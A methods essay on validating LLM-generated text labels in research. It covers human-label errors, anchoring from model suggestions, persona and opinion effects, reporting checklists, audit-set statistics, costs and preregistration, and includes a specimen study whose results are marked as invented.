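A correction can only make the result match what the human labels would give. Suppose the coders in the example also see the famous names, and wrongly label 5% of the negative texts in that group positive. They would report 43% instead of 40%, and the corrected result would show a false gap of 3 points. Human coders did react to party names in the Austrian experiment, so it makes sense to remove names from the validation texts when the names are not part of the construct.

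Chew and Williams (2026) show in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that errors in human labels can seriously bias a finding. They used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions to estimate how personal attacks relate to whether an editor was logged in. The reference value, from a separate panel of crowd workers, was −1.42 in log-odds. When they corrected an automatic classifier with the combined label of two other groups of crowd workers, the estimate was about −1.09, and none of the confidence intervals from 200 simulated studies contained the reference value. Combining the labels did not solve the problem because difficult texts can mislead both groups.

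Their remedy is to have an expert review a random part of the validation sample. In the simulation, coders labelled 10% of the comments, and the reference label stood in for an expert's decision on about a quarter of those. The average estimate was within 0.01 of the reference value. The expert should review disagreements more often, but also some texts on which the coders agree. Otherwise, mistakes the coders share would go unnoticed. The method still depends on the expert being right.

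Showing coders the model's labels creates a different problem. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers. Most labelled quotes from New York community conversations about COVID-19, using a codebook with 20 labels. Five people labelled each quote, either without help or with suggestions from a model.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The suggestions did not save time, although people felt more confident in their labels.

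GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels that people assigned without help. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Without help, people labelled 4 quotes as mentioning data as a reason for a vaccine decision, but with suggestions they labelled 19, which made one of the rarest motivations look fairly common.

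Some of the suggestions may have been right, since people can easily overlook a label in a codebook of 20. The experiment had no independent ground truth to settle this. Experts might also resist poor suggestions better than crowd workers. Even so, the human labels were no longer an independent check on the model.

If the coders in the example saw the model's labels and accepted half of its mistakes, the model's measured accuracy would rise from 86% to 93%. The correction would then remove only half of the false gap, leaving 4 points. Coders should therefore label the validation sample before they see any of the model's labels.

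## What should a study report about personas and surface cues?

Even when a study publishes its labels, readers can't tell what those labels would have been without a role in the prompt or a famous name in the text, unless the researchers test this and report the result.

A study should at least report its exact prompts, whether its main finding holds when any role is removed from the prompt, and how the model's labels compare with independent human labels in each group. Published checklists include the prompts but mostly omit whether a role, a surface cue or a stated opinion changed the labels. Testing for this is cheap. A hypothetical study of 2,000 texts would need about 46,500 model calls, which would cost about $155 at 2023 prices for short texts. The human labels would cost about five times as much.

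### What do Camuffo and colleagues ask for?

Camuffo and colleagues recommend a neutral persona by default. If a role is part of the construct, as in a study of how investors judge start-ups, the researcher should report how the labels change without it. They also ask for:

- the agreement between different models, as a kappa with a 95% interval;
- the share of texts that the model declined to label, if the prompt allowed this;
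- spot checks of whether the model's written reasons fit its labels;
- the exact model version, and results on a fixed audit set before and after any change;
- in studies that test hypotheses, estimates with and without a correction based on human labels.

The interval for kappa comes from bootstrapping. The researcher draws a new sample from the labelled texts thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

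Using several models is uncommon, at least in some fields. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little training text, and only one of those papers combined the verdicts of several judges.

The rule about roles is too narrow. A researcher who used the role "experienced research assistant" despite the advice would not have to test removing it, because it is not part of any construct. It makes more sense to report a comparison with and without the role for any role in the final prompt.

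More seriously, Camuffo and colleagues recommend canary items and belief-flip probes but leave the results of both out of their lists of what to report. Researchers could find a deference gap of 18 points, use the labels anyway and still comply with the lists.

They also consider human labels for 5% to 10% of the corpus enough for a correction. For 2,000 texts, that is 100 to 200 labels, but Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that correction methods became unstable below 200. The precision of a correction depends mainly on the number of human labels, not on their share of the corpus.

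### What do other checklists require?

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) presents a checklist called GUIDE-LLM. The researchers started with 29 candidate items, revised them after a first survey of experts, and kept those that more than two-thirds of 80 experts voted to include. The 14 remaining items cover topics including the model version, its settings, the exact prompts, any human checks of the output, and conflicts of interest. The checklist reflects a consensus among researchers, but following it is not a condition of publication. Camuffo and colleagues want journals to make authors confirm that they followed a checklist.

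A study could follow GUIDE-LLM by printing a prompt that tells the model to act as an environmental activist, without reporting that this role had reversed the labels. GUIDE-LLM makes comparisons with other models and checks for bias optional because they did not get enough votes. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that the vote may have excluded items that are important only in some studies, and that some of the paper's authors were on the expert panel.

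*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer list of 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge. The questions cover the role assigned in the prompt, the models and prompts that the researchers tried, the results of those trials, and why they stopped. The answers are more useful than the final prompt alone because they show how many alternatives the researchers rejected.

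The cards also include questions about whether the test data included hard cases and whether the researchers tested validity and reliability. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest deciding what the model should not do and designing tests for that. These tests could easily include canary items, but none of the cards' questions mention canary items, removing a role or stating an opinion. A researcher could answer the question about validity with a correlation between human and model scores, which can be high even if the model gives texts higher scores for being long.

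Some checklists come closer to covering stability. One in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) includes items for reporting the consistency of the model's outputs and the characteristics of any models used for labelling.

### Can 50 items show that a model has changed?

Fang and colleagues warn that companies can change their models without telling users, and an audit set is meant to detect such changes. Besides the sizes already given (100 items by default, 30 to 50 for simple categories), Camuffo and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items when there are more than five categories. About 60% should be clear cases, 30% borderline and 10% unusual. Nobody may edit the set afterwards, and the researcher publishes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file is altered.

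The study continues if kappa changes by less than 0.05 and stops if it changes by 0.10 or more. Researchers should investigate any change in between.

With 50 items, two extra mistakes are enough to cross the first threshold, and an unchanged model could easily make them.

Suppose that half of the items should get a yes, so that kappa changes by twice as much as accuracy. Suppose also that rerunning the same model changes 8% of its labels, and that each change is equally likely to correct a mistake or introduce one. The standard error of the change in kappa over n items is then:

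2 × √(0.08 / n)

For 50 items, this is 0.08. About 44% of reruns would show a change of at least 0.05, and about 20% would show a change of at least 0.10, which would stop the study for no reason.

An audit would need about 1,000 items to detect a real change of 0.05 four times out of five, and about 250 to detect a change of 0.10. Repeated draws help because majority labels change less often. If only 2% of labels changed between runs, about 12% of audits with 50 items would cross the 0.05 threshold by chance.

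The thresholds are therefore useful only for detecting large changes. Kappa also stays the same if an update corrects six labels and spoils six others, even though all the new mistakes could favour one of the groups that the study compares. The researcher should also count how many labels changed in each group, and in which direction.

### Which statistics can mislead?

Some reliability statistics reflect the texts more than the model. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and Zhu built each answer from some of them, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which facts each answer contained. It gave usable output for 180 answers, and 4.7% of its verdicts on those were wrong.

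One statistic that researchers might use here is KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist rank the answers consistently:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

K is the number of items on the checklist, p is the share of answers that satisfy an item, and s² is the variance of the total scores. In the correct verdicts, each fact appeared in about 55% of answers, so the sum of p(1 − p) is about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.475. The total scores had a standard deviation of 2.16, which gives a variance of 4.67. The result is:

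10/9 × (1 − 2.475 / 4.67) = 0.52

Claude's own verdicts also gave 0.52. A judge that never made a mistake would have scored the same, so this figure doesn't show that Claude is an unreliable judge. If the answers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.8, even a perfect judge would have scored only 0.26. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with Claude's error rate scored anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed.

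The error rates are much more informative. Claude accepted 10.4% of the facts missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the researcher can see which lines to rewrite. Zhu tested only one model on artificial answers, but the point about KR-20 follows from the formula, so it applies to any judge.

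Leaving out unusable output can also make a judge look better. With a pass mark of five facts, Claude's pass-or-fail decisions were 92.8% accurate on the 180 answers. If the other 30 count as mistakes, accuracy falls to 79.5%.

Kappa can mislead when it compares repeated answers about a single text. Camuffo and colleagues asked six models the investor question 20 times each and matched the answers run by run. The average kappa was only 0.026, which they interpret as disagreement about the construct.

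But two copies of the same model would also have a kappa near zero in this test. If each chooses business A in 80% of runs, they will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of runs, the share expected by chance. The models' share of A answers ranged from 15% to 100%, which is better evidence that they disagree. Kappa between models is informative only when they label many different texts.

### A specimen report

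Suppose an accelerator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, provides 1,000 business plans that it accepted and 1,000 that it rejected. A researcher wants to know whether the accepted plans more often contain good evidence of demand. This is the main prompt:

> Does this business plan give good evidence that customers want the product? Good evidence means sales, orders or a trial with real customers. Forecasts and opinions do not count. Answer "yes" or "no", or "cannot judge" if part of the plan is missing. Use only the text of the plan.

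The investor version begins with "You are an investor." and the founder version with "You are the founder of a start-up." The two opinion versions end with "I think the evidence is good." and "I think the evidence is weak." The researcher uses five wordings of each version, takes the majority label for each plan, and prints all the wordings in an appendix. The researcher also reports the model's exact name, version and settings, and the dates of the runs.

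| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Names | Placeholders replace all companies, founders and backers |
| Output | None unusable; "cannot judge" for 6 accepted and 18 rejected plans, counted as "no" |
| Paraphrase floor | 7% |
| Investor role | Flip rate 8%; net shift −3.5 points |
| Founder role | Flip rate 15%; net shift +5.5 points |
| Length, 100 canary items | 96% correct when length agrees with the answer, 93% when it is neutral, 85% when it conflicts; gap 11 points (95% interval 3 to 19) |
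| Stated opinion, 200 plans | 51% yes after the favourable opinion, 43% after the unfavourable one; stance effect 8 points (3 to 13) |
| Second model | Kappa 0.74 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Audit set, 100 plans | Kappa with human labels 0.70 to 0.76 in five early runs, 0.73 after the study |
| Human labels | 200 random plans per group, two coders, neither of whom saw the model's labels |

The investor role's flip rate is barely above the floor, but its flips lean towards "no", so the report needs both the flip rate and the net shift. The stance effect doesn't distort the main labels, because the main prompt contains no opinion. The effect is still a good reason to keep the hypothesis out of the prompt.

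The researcher then estimates the main finding under each role. The gap is the share of accepted plans that have good evidence minus the share of rejected plans that do, in percentage points.

| Role | Accepted | Rejected | Gap in the model's labels | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 40% | +12 (7.7 to 16.3) | +7 (−0.7 to 14.7) |
| Investor | 47% | 38% | +9 (4.7 to 13.3) | +8 (0.4 to 15.6) |
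| Founder | 60% | 43% | +17 (12.7 to 21.3) | +6 (−2.2 to 14.2) |

Without a role, the model's share of yes labels in the validation sample was 6 points higher than the coders' for accepted plans and 1 point higher for rejected plans. The corrected gap is therefore 12 − (6 − 1) = 7 points.

The uncorrected gap nearly doubles between the investor and founder roles, while the corrected gaps differ by only 2 points. The canary items suggest that length is one reason for the correction. If accepted plans tend to be longer, a model that favours length will give them too many yes labels. The accepted plans probably contain more evidence of demand, but the corrected interval without a role includes zero, so the researcher needs more human labels to be confident of a difference.

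### What do the checks cost?

| Task | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Main labels | 2,000 plans × 5 wordings | 10,000 |
| Investor and founder roles | 2,000 plans × 5 wordings × 2 roles | 20,000 |
| Second model | 2,000 plans × 5 wordings | 10,000 |
| Canary items | 100 items × 3 versions × 5 wordings | 1,500 |
| Stated opinions | 200 plans × 2 opinions × 5 wordings | 2,000 |
| Audit set | 100 plans × 5 wordings × 6 runs | 3,000 |
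| Total | | 46,500 |

The researcher can calculate the flip rates and the paraphrase floor from labels already collected for the main finding, so they need no extra model calls.

This comes to $155 at a third of a cent per label, the price Gilardi and colleagues paid for tweets and news articles. Labeling long business plans might cost several times as much. If two coders each spend three minutes on each of the 400 validation plans, they need 40 hours in total, which costs $800 at $20 an hour. Writing and checking 100 canary items also takes time.

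The full sampling plan that Camuffo and colleagues recommend costs more. With three wordings, 20 draws and two models, labeling 2,000 texts takes 240,000 calls for a single role, or about $800. They allow a single draw per prompt for the final labels once the researcher has fixed the rules for combining answers, so it makes sense to do most of the repeated sampling on a few hundred texts.

In the specimen study, the human labels changed the conclusion most, reducing a clear gap of 12 points to an uncertain one of 7. A small study should keep human labels before anything else, and if people can label all the texts, it may not need the model. It should also keep several wordings, canary items for a cue that differs between the groups, and, if it gave the model a role, a comparison without that role.

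For 300 texts, five wordings with and without a role take 3,000 calls. Fifty canary items in two versions add 500 calls. Together they cost about $12. With only 50 canary items, the interval for the gap would be about 11 points on either side, so they would reliably reveal only a large problem. The study can skip the belief-flip probe if its prompt states no opinion or hypothesis. It can skip the audit set if it collects all the labels from one model version within a few days.

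### Do checklists invite selective reporting?

A checklist can become a formality, so it may do little on its own to improve reporting. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined how papers on language technology reported their human labelling between 2018 and 2025. It found no evidence that a checklist the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced in 2022 led to a substantial immediate improvement. However, the average may hide progress in some kinds of study, and reporting may have started to improve before the checklist.

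Researchers can also choose which results to put on the form. Suppose a model has a real deference gap of 11 points. In a test set with 50 canary items per version, the gap would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. A researcher who built three such sets and reported only the most favourable result would have nearly a 90% chance of reporting no significant gap.

In the specimen study, the corrected gap is statistically significant under the investor role but not without a role, although the two estimates differ by only 1 point. A researcher who chose the role after seeing the results could present the investor version as a clear finding.

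Preregistration makes it harder to choose a prompt or role after seeing the results. Before labelling the corpus, the researcher publishes a dated plan that lists the prompts, the main role, the canary items, the rule for combining labels and the main estimate. In the specimen study, that estimate would be the corrected gap from the prompt without a role. The researcher could still report results for the other roles, but only as checks.

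The plan also has to settle details that a published protocol leaves open. Camuffo and colleagues treat a change in kappa of just over 0.05 as a warning in one place and as a reason to return to the old model in another. In their main text, they recommend a more complex way of combining labels when kappa is below 0.6, but in an appendix the threshold is 0.4.

The checklists can support such a plan. In the *GUIDE-LLM* template, researchers report whether they planned their changes to the prompt or made them after seeing interim results. *GUIDE-LLM* also recommends filling in the template during the study, when failed attempts are harder to forget.

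Preregistration is easier to evade with a model than with human participants, because a researcher can have the model label the whole corpus in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. The researcher can limit this by collecting the human labels after registration, since the corrected result then depends on labels that didn't exist when the plan was registered. The researcher can also develop the prompts on a few hundred texts, register the plan, and publish a log of every later call.

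Preregistration doesn't make the labels more accurate. The uncorrected gap of 12 points would still be too large if the researcher had registered it as the main result.
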